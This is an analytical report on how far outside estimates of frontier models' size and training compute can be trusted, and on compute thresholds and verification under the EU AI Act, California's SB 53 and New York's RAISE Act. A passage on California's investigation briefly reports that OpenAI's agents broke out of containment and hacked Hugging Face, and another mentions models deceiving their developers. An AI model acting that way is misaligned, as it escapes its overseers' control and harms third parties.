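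The revised estimate can't be scored, because Nesov fitted it to the disclosure. A single limit also gives little information about what was wrong with the original estimate. The assumed cluster may have been too large, the number format may have been wrong, or both, and McCandlish's statement fits several combinations equally well.

The original guess is wrong by at least a factor of three if the Opus 4 models are among those under 1e26 FLOP. McCandlish didn't name any models, but he spoke of ones released in 2026, which excludes Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and includes Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Nesov thinks that all of these are probably under 1e26 FLOP and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are over it.

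The word "most" somewhat supports this reading. Anthropic released at least twelve models in 2026, counting each version number separately: Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If Mythos Preview, the three Fable models and the three Opus 4 models were all over the limit, that would be seven of the twelve, and "most" would be false. This isn't proof, because Anthropic may have released more small models, and some of the Fable models may be under the limit. But Opus 4.x is probably under it, which would make Nesov's guess at least three times too high.

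The counting rules could still explain some of the gap. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 by continuing to train an older base, partly on the outputs of a Mythos model. Anthropic may not count the Mythos model's training towards the total for Opus, and an outsider who did would get a higher number without being wrong about the chips.

Epoch AI's database fares better because it contains so few estimates to check. Before 2026, Epoch AI estimated 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, well below Anthropic's limit. It imputed the figure from test scores and graded it "Low-precision". For newer models it often gives no number. An Epoch AI table of test results marks Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 as "Unknown" in what appears to be the column for confidence. McCandlish's statement therefore doesn't contradict Epoch AI on any particular Claude model.

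Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimated was trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, and projected from the trend that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic, which might have been expected to train several of them, says that most of its models stayed below that threshold. Nobody can score the forecast properly unless the other developers publish comparable figures.

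Nesov has also cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has delayed to January 2027. The estimate fell from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27. A single sentence about unnamed models prompted this fourfold cut, so the earlier number must have had little direct evidence behind it.

### Whether the Grok estimates matched

Thompson presents the Grok models as the clearest test of his method. On 15 November 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Thompson had estimated about 3 trillion for each, and he counts both estimates as exact matches.

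Both estimates appear to predate Musk's statement. Thompson's page dates both to July 2025 in one place and the Grok-3 estimate to February 2025 in another, but either date is months before Musk spoke. However, Thompson's account was written in April 2026, so readers must rely on his word for what the table contained earlier. A copy of the table archived before November 2025 would settle the question.

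The scorecard has one row for Grok-3 and Grok-4 because the two matches are not independent. Thompson estimated Grok-4's size from xAI's statements that it was an upgrade in post-training and reinforcement learning, not a new pretrained model. Given those statements, anyone who was right about Grok-3's size would also be right about Grok-4's.

The estimate's independence is harder to judge. Thompson says it drew on Grok-3's test scores and on xAI's disclosure that its Colossus data centre had more than 100,000 H100s. But he also says he has private channels to several developers, and that what he learns through them directly shapes some entries. He doesn't say whether xAI is one of those developers. If somebody at xAI had told him the size, the match would reflect his contacts rather than his skill at estimating.

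The estimate may also have been right by luck, since it was a round number. If Grok-3 was equally likely to have any whole number of trillions from one to six, a random guess would be right one time in six. Thompson's table covers more than 800 models, and he chose this family as his worked example after learning the answer. To judge the method, readers would need every estimate that can now be checked against a disclosure, including the wrong ones.

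Thompson also says that an estimate shown as 2 trillion means about 1 to 3 trillion. The same proportional margin gives a range of 1.5 to 4.5 trillion for Grok-3. The disclosed value falls inside that range, but so would many other values.

Musk's figure is also one of the few checks on Li's knowledge test for a closed model. Li's April 2026 version estimated that Grok-3 had 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok-4 had 3.2 trillion. These estimates differ from Musk's 3 trillion by factors of about 1.4 and 1.1, and both 90% intervals contain his figure. They came out after Musk's statement, so they can't go on the scorecard, but Li calculated them from open models without using his number. The results are not encouraging, however, because the two models are the same size and Li's method made Grok-4 about 50% larger, presumably because xAI's additional training helped it answer more of the questions.

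### Why estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to assume that a trend will continue. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used far more compute than the last, and people expected other developers' models to grow in the same way. But Google made PaLM 2 smaller than PaLM. Mollick placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the wrong generation. When Anthropic corrected him, it encouraged this kind of extrapolation by adding that its future models would be much bigger. They may have been, but nearly two years later most of its new releases were still under 1e26 FLOP.

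In the article that accompanied McCandlish's statement, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason for the broken trend. According to 机器之心's summary, better algorithms have contributed so much of the recent progress that a run's total compute is now a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. Anyone who inferred a proportional increase in compute from Claude's improvement would have overestimated the compute used.

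A second mistake is to assume that all of a company's computing went into one model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so one quarter's spending would buy about 70 such runs. Anthropic pays different prices and uses other chips as well, but a 70-fold gap is too large for that to matter much.

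Most of that computing goes to customers, experiments and smaller jobs. Transformer quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that experiments are essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run.

Even for a single training run, a wrong guess about the number format can double the estimate. Nesov assumed 8-bit arithmetic because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips give it a strong advantage. That was reasonable evidence of where the industry was going, but it only weakly indicated what Anthropic had done with an older model.

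Confusing total with active parameters can produce an even larger error. Using the total count from GPT-4's leaked figures would raise the compute estimate from 2.2e25 to 1.4e26 FLOP. The mistake is easy to make because executives rarely say which count they mean. Musk, for example, called the Grok base a 3-trillion-parameter model, presumably meaning the total.

Copying then makes guesses look like facts. Thompson prints estimates in italics to distinguish them from disclosed values, but the italics disappear when someone copies the number into another list. *LLM Timeline*, a website that lists model releases, gives a figure of 3,000 billion parameters for Grok 4.2, beside the note "No details provided", and 400 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It marks neither figure as an estimate, although Anthropic has never published a parameter count for Sonnet 4.6.

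Thompson's own page has a similar problem. He writes that detailed releases from developers give him "ground truth" for checking his estimates, but he lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens beside two models whose weights OpenAI did publish. OpenAI has disclosed neither number for GPT-4o. If Thompson uses that row to calibrate other estimates, any error in it will carry over to them.

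The same thing can happen with methods that look independent. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), Thompson's newsletter on Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the model's size from its price, the sizes and prices of similar models, the supply of chips and the number of users. Thompson put the model at about 5 trillion parameters and later counted Li's 5.3 trillion as a match. But Li's method gave 2.4 trillion when the model answered without reasoning first. The match depends on which of Li's two numbers is used, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed either one.

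### Which models get disclosed

The scorecard can make outsiders look more accurate than they are, because true claims about a model's origin are more likely to be scored than false ones. Mistral confirmed the miqu leak after anyone could download the weights, and Cursor acknowledged using Kimi after users had found the name in its software. Denying either would have been pointless. A company can ignore a false but plausible claim of the same kind, and the claim then stays off the scorecard.

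For compute, the selection may work the other way. Anthropic contacted Mollick because his figure was too high, and McCandlish wrote because people were overestimating. An estimate that was too low or about right would have given the company less reason to respond. Every scored miss was too high partly because those are the errors developers want to correct, so it would be a mistake to divide all outside estimates by three.

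Disclosed models also tend to differ from secret ones. Developers that publish sizes and token counts mostly release their weights too, and their models are usually smaller than the best closed ones. OpenAI confirmed hidden sizes for models it had already replaced with better ones. Developers guard the facts about their newest and largest models most closely, so outsiders have the least to check their estimates of those models against.

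Error rates measured on open models probably understate the errors on closed ones. Epoch AI's imputation from test scores and Li's knowledge test were both typically off by about a factor of two on models with known values. For GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which lay beyond the range of the models used to fit the curves, each estimate was uncertain by a factor of four or more.

Closed developers may also be unusually efficient or inefficient. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other companies' numbers but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is true, a curve fitted to open models will overestimate Anthropic's compute, and testing the curve on open models would not reveal the error.

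Estimates for xAI would probably err in the other direction. Transformer reported that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet people didn't consider it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If so, an investigator who estimated compute from test scores would put Grok 4's too low and Claude's too high, and might conclude that the two companies had used about the same amount.

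## Using outside estimates in oversight and transparency rules

A mistake about how much compute a company used can have legal consequences. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or developers need closer oversight.

### Three laws and two thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate models below this threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

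California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

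Both states add a revenue test. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents, and the main fines don't apply to them.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
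| Threshold | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 operations | 1e26 operations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who calculates | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the figure | The European Commission, in notifications and on request | Nobody, unless an investigator demands it | Nobody, unless the regulator adds a rule |
| What the public gets | A list of models with systemic risk | No compute figure | A list of large frontier developers |
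| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird.

Ritchie's remark that companies already need their compute figures for regulators fits Europe better than the United States. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute. A Californian developer needs the figure to know whether SB 53 applies, but the law doesn't require it to report the figure to anyone.

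The public report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model gives its release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. A system card, the document that many developers publish with a new model, can serve as this report. Companies also publish system cards for smaller models, so a card doesn't show whether a model is above or below the 1e26 threshold.

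New York will give the public slightly more information. Large frontier developers will have to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish their names. Only companies that have trained a model above 1e26 operations, or started to, have to file, so the list will indicate who has at least one such model, but not which model or how far above the threshold it is.

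The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks while government bodies check what they claim. But the law gives those bodies no reported figure for training compute to check. It bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, so the ban might not cover a false FLOP count.

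### What counts towards the total

California and New York count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On the most natural reading, a company that builds on someone else's model must also include the compute used to train that base model. Cursor would then need Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 to calculate the total for Composer 2.

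Neither state's definition mentions the compute used to generate training data with another model, but the EU Act's preamble counts it. A small model trained on a much larger one's outputs could therefore have a higher compute total under the EU Act than under California's definition. An outsider who doesn't know how the developer made its data can't tell how large the difference is.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that training on images and audio can take more calculations than training on text, and that a model's architecture can raise or lower the count considerably. The unit also causes confusion, as when CSIS expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", a measure of chip speed, whereas the laws refer to the total number of operations.

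The number of models a regulator would have to check also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, but warns that some laws may count each released version separately. Its forecast of about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 counts only new training runs. Its other scenarios range from 10 to 80 models, and from 61 to 528 for 2030.

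### How likely is a model to be over the line?

Suppose an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 5e25 FLOP, as Epoch AI did for GPT-5. The American threshold is twice as high. The chance that the model exceeds it depends on how accurate the estimate is.

If the error is symmetric and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the calculation for an estimate good to a factor of 10 takes three steps:

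1. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. A factor of 10 is 1 on the logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61.
2. The threshold is a factor of 2 above the estimate, which is 0.30 on the same scale, or about half a standard deviation.
3. About 31% of a bell curve lies more than half a standard deviation above its centre.

The next table repeats this calculation for other estimates and for the ranges Epoch AI attaches to its three confidence grades. Each entry is the chance that the true figure is above 1e26.

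| Outside estimate | Good to a factor of 3 | Good to a factor of 10 | Good to a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e25 FLOP | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5e25 FLOP | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 1e26 FLOP | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2e26 FLOP | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5e26 FLOP | 99% | 87% | 78% |

To be 95% sure that a model was above the compute threshold, a regulator would need an estimate that exceeded the threshold by the full error factor, which means 3e26 FLOP for the best grade of estimate, 1e27 for the middle grade and 3.1e27 for the worst.

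Some real models are easy to classify. If Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 for Grok-3 is good to a factor of 3, there is about a 1% chance that the model was below 1e26. Epoch AI also lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26, but gives that estimate its lowest grade. With an error of up to a factor of 31, the chance that Opus 4 is above 1e26 is about 58%, so the estimate hardly helps to classify it.

These percentages assume that outsiders guess too high as often as too low, but every scored miss so far was too high. If the method behind the 5e25 estimate typically gave answers twice the true value, the three chances would fall from 15%, 31% and 37% to about 2%, 16% and 25%. The record is too short to tell whether this correction is right.

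The same problem arises at the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP. In a mid-2025 search, Epoch AI estimated that 33 models were above the threshold and thought another 22 were below it but couldn't rule them out. It put Mistral Large, one of the 33, at 1.1e25 FLOP. Even if that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the chance that the model is above the threshold is only about 56%.

Epoch AI put Inflection-2.5 on the list because of a judgement call. Its developer, Inflection, said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4e24 FLOP using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the older Inflection-2, and the new model performed better, so Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much. That assumption is reasonable for a database, but a company could fairly object if a regulator treated it as a finding.

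### What an estimate can justify

A 15% chance that a model exceeded 1e26 operations is enough to justify asking the developer, because a letter takes little effort and the developer already has the answer. The reply also creates a record that investigators can later compare with internal documents.

In the table's 5e25 row, the chance that the model is over the threshold rises from 15% to 37% only because the estimate is less certain. If an estimator knows almost nothing about a model, the chance that the model is over any nearby threshold will be close to half. The higher percentage is therefore a good reason to ask for the figure, but not to accuse anyone of hiding it.

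An inspection or a subpoena is burdensome, so a regulator should want something more specific than an outside estimate before using either. Purchase records for a large cluster would help, as would a report from a credible employee, who could settle a question that satellite images and price lists leave open. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it.

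California's investigation of OpenAI began without an estimate of training FLOP, and it shows how quickly a state can move when it has a specific incident to pursue. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the formal investigation in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. He announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By mid-November the state had sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

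An outside estimate alone can hardly support a penalty. In an ordinary civil case, the state has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and an estimate of 5e25 doesn't meet that standard at any of the three grades. An estimate of 2e26 would technically meet it. But if a regulator fined ten companies based on estimates of 2e26, each accurate to within a factor of 10, about three would have been under the threshold. By the time a case reached a judge, the state could have demanded the developer's training records, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

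SB 53 punishes large developers that fail to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow their own framework, or that make prohibited false statements. Training a model with more than 1e26 operations is not itself a violation, so the state would have to prove one of these violations as well as the amount of compute.

### Whether to lower the threshold to 1e25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a lower American threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 1e25 FLOP to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that legislators may eventually want a threshold based on capabilities, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

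Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises a similar concern about SB 53's fixed compute threshold. It gives 16 months as the usual doubling time for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a developer could match today's 1e26 FLOP model with 1e25 FLOP in about four and a half years. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP suggests that some important models already fall below the threshold.

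McCandlish also blamed the 1e26 compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face hack outside regulation, as IT之家 reported. But according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which could refer to harm instead of compute. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A hack that hurt nobody could easily fall outside all four, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that.

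David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that a threshold of 1e25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about compute, because 1e25 FLOP costs about $14 million at typical rental prices, which many start-ups could afford. But few start-ups would meet either of the financial tests in Anthropic's June framework. If the bill keeps those tests, his warning applies mainly to companies that are already large.

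The money tests are also much easier for outsiders to check. A company's revenue appears in securities filings and in accounts that journalists obtain, often to within a few per cent, while its training compute may be uncertain by a factor of ten. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions in SB 53, and must consider, among other things, whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

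By that standard, a lower threshold would help with the leading models. If a model's estimate is 5e25, it is unclear whether the model exceeds 1e26, but the probability that it exceeds 1e25 is 78% to 99%, depending on the estimate's grade. The doubtful cases would then be smaller models, and the money tests would exclude many of their developers.

### Could outsiders expose a false data summary?

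Rules on training data have no compute threshold. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template asks for the amount of data in broad bands, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%. California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about their training data since January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, according to the California Legislature's preface to SB 53.

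AB 2013 requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data. They must state where the data came from, when they collected it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. They can give the number of data points as a general range.

Outsiders could test some of these statements with the methods described earlier.

| Claim in a summary | Evidence that could contradict it | Strength |
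|---|---|---|
| The developer stopped collecting data in March | The model reliably describes events from June without searching the web | Strong |
| The data contains no copyrighted books | The model recites long passages from one | Strong |
| The developer did not use a certain website | The model recognises a random string that the site's owner planted there | Strong, if the owner planted it in time |
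| Most of the text is English | The order of merges in the tokeniser | Weak, because the tokeniser may be older than the model |
| The data contains no output from other companies' models | The model gives another model's name as its own | Weak, because such text is all over the web |
| The developer bought its books | Nothing in the model's output | None |

Authors care most about the last row. Checking it would require internal records like those the courts obtained from Meta and Anthropic.

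A summary can also be so general that a test could contradict almost nothing in it. If a developer reports using "publicly available internet data, licensed data and data from users" and its model then recites a newspaper article, the article could have come from any of the three categories. Europe's list of domains is more specific, but a publisher missing from it can't conclude that the developer didn't scrape its site, because the site may have ranked below the top 10%.

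Tests on whole collections of text could reveal some omissions from the list. A newspaper that tests thousands of its articles together and finds strong signs that a model was trained on them could reasonably ask why its domain is missing. But few publishers can meet the conditions for such a test on a closed model.

### Should companies publish training compute?

Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data argued in December 2026 that companies should have to publish how much compute went into each model. They chose compute because companies already record it and could release the figures immediately, whereas reporting on security incidents or risk testing might need new systems. They also argued that the companies should act on their leaders' public statements. Sam Altman had said in September that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,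 had written that the public "deserves to know what is going on".

Ritchie, one of the three, adds that half of the models, mostly frontier ones, are missing from their chart of training compute.

The strongest objection is that a rival could combine a published total with an estimate of the model's size to work out roughly how much data the developer used. The total alone reveals less, because many combinations of size and data give the same figure. Rounding would protect the developer further, and a figure rounded to the nearest factor of two would still be far more accurate than most outside estimates. McCandlish accepted the competitive disadvantage of publishing Anthropic's upper limit because he thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

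Another objection is that the numbers would not be comparable. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, predicted that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and said that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. His first complaint is fair, because the counting convention can change the total by a factor of two, and leaving out synthetic data could change it by more. Regulators could fix this by requiring each company to state its accounting method beside the number. In his second complaint, he confuses the number of operations with their cost, since a multiplication adds one to the total on any chip.

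Critics also say that compute no longer tracks capability well. That is a good argument against using compute alone to decide which models to regulate, but not against publishing the figures. Bachler and colleagues want the figures published so that people can see how much progress comes from better methods.

Anthropic's framework calls for developers to publish safety frameworks, system cards and six-monthly risk reports, but not their training compute, which is less disclosure than Our World in Data would like. It also classes a model's cost and size as confidential information that an outside evaluator must not disclose.

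### Confidential reports and inside evaluators

A developer could instead report its training compute only to a regulator, which would let the state classify a model without revealing the figure to competitors. The reporting channels mostly exist already. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and it exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Adding training compute to them would be a small change.

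New York may not need a new law for this. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could ask for each frontier model's total training compute and publish only a range, such as 1e26 to 3e26 FLOP.

Both states also let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish. In New York, a developer that redacts a required document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). California has the same rule. If either state required those documents to include compute, a developer might redact the figure from the public version, but an investigator could later demand it.

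Under confidential reporting, though, researchers would still have to rely on outside estimates to work out what drives AI progress, and nobody could check whether the regulator had understood the figures.

Evaluators with access to a company's internal records could partly fill this gap. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had seen internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. No one without internal data could have reached that estimate with the same confidence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

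A few weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had set a standard that this assessment seems to miss. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie, but wants them to see enough evidence to form their own view. This would let other companies copy good practices, bring in scientists who have no stake in going faster, and make it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. Cotra concedes that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. But when a company redacts most of the best evidence, readers still have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

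Cotra also worries that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Claims about training compute can be specific enough to check. An evaluator could read the training logs, apply the law's accounting rules and publish one sentence confirming that training a model took fewer than 1e26 operations. Readers would have to trust the evaluator only on a narrow point of fact, and the developer would reveal almost nothing.

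Under Anthropic's proposal, it isn't clear that an evaluator could settle which models a law covers. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, but neither has to include the training compute. It could ask relevant questions and get reasonable answers. But it could not publish a model's cost, and readers could work that out fairly closely from a precise compute figure. If lawmakers wanted evaluators to settle which models are covered, the law would have to explicitly permit them to publish the answer.

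New York legislators are considering a stronger measure, a bill on third-party verification of whether developers comply with the state's transparency and safety requirements (New York State Senate, 2026). Senator Gounardes introduced it in May.

### Auditable compute logs

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more thorough system for verifying a company's promise to slow down, which requires knowing how much of its computing goes into making its AI more capable. The company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, time and owner, and any other jobs that job started. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would then publish each category's share of its computing, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

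In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle and the rest goes to other work. The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had labelled as unrelated to capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked, so a company that hid a big training run under a harmless label would risk having to describe it.

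Dean and Larsen say this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that companies would use unlogged outside computing or mislabel capability work. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

That would be impressive accuracy for an estimate of a company's total computing, but it isn't enough to classify one model. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 70 training runs of 1e26 FLOP. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, the error could be as large as about four such runs.

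An auditor could still use the same logs to assess a single released model, by finding every job that contributed to it and adding up the operations instead of checking the shares. The proposed entry for a research job records its code and datasets but not the model it produces, so a compute law would need to add a field for that. The auditor would also need the utilisation, which the company can measure but outsiders have to guess.

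Undeclared computing is harder to deal with. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 32,500 chips for 90 days. Those chips and their supporting equipment draw about 47 megawatts. Satellite images and power permits can reveal a site that large, but not what the chips are doing. A run of 1e25 FLOP over the same period needs a tenth as many chips and less than 5 megawatts, so it could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre.

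People who hope to enforce international agreements by monitoring large clusters worry that companies may be able to train frontier models with well under 1e26 FLOP. Regulators would then have to watch many more sites, including ones that rent out chips by the hour. In response to Anthropic's figures, backslashN pointed out that such plans assume dangerous models need clusters large enough to monitor.
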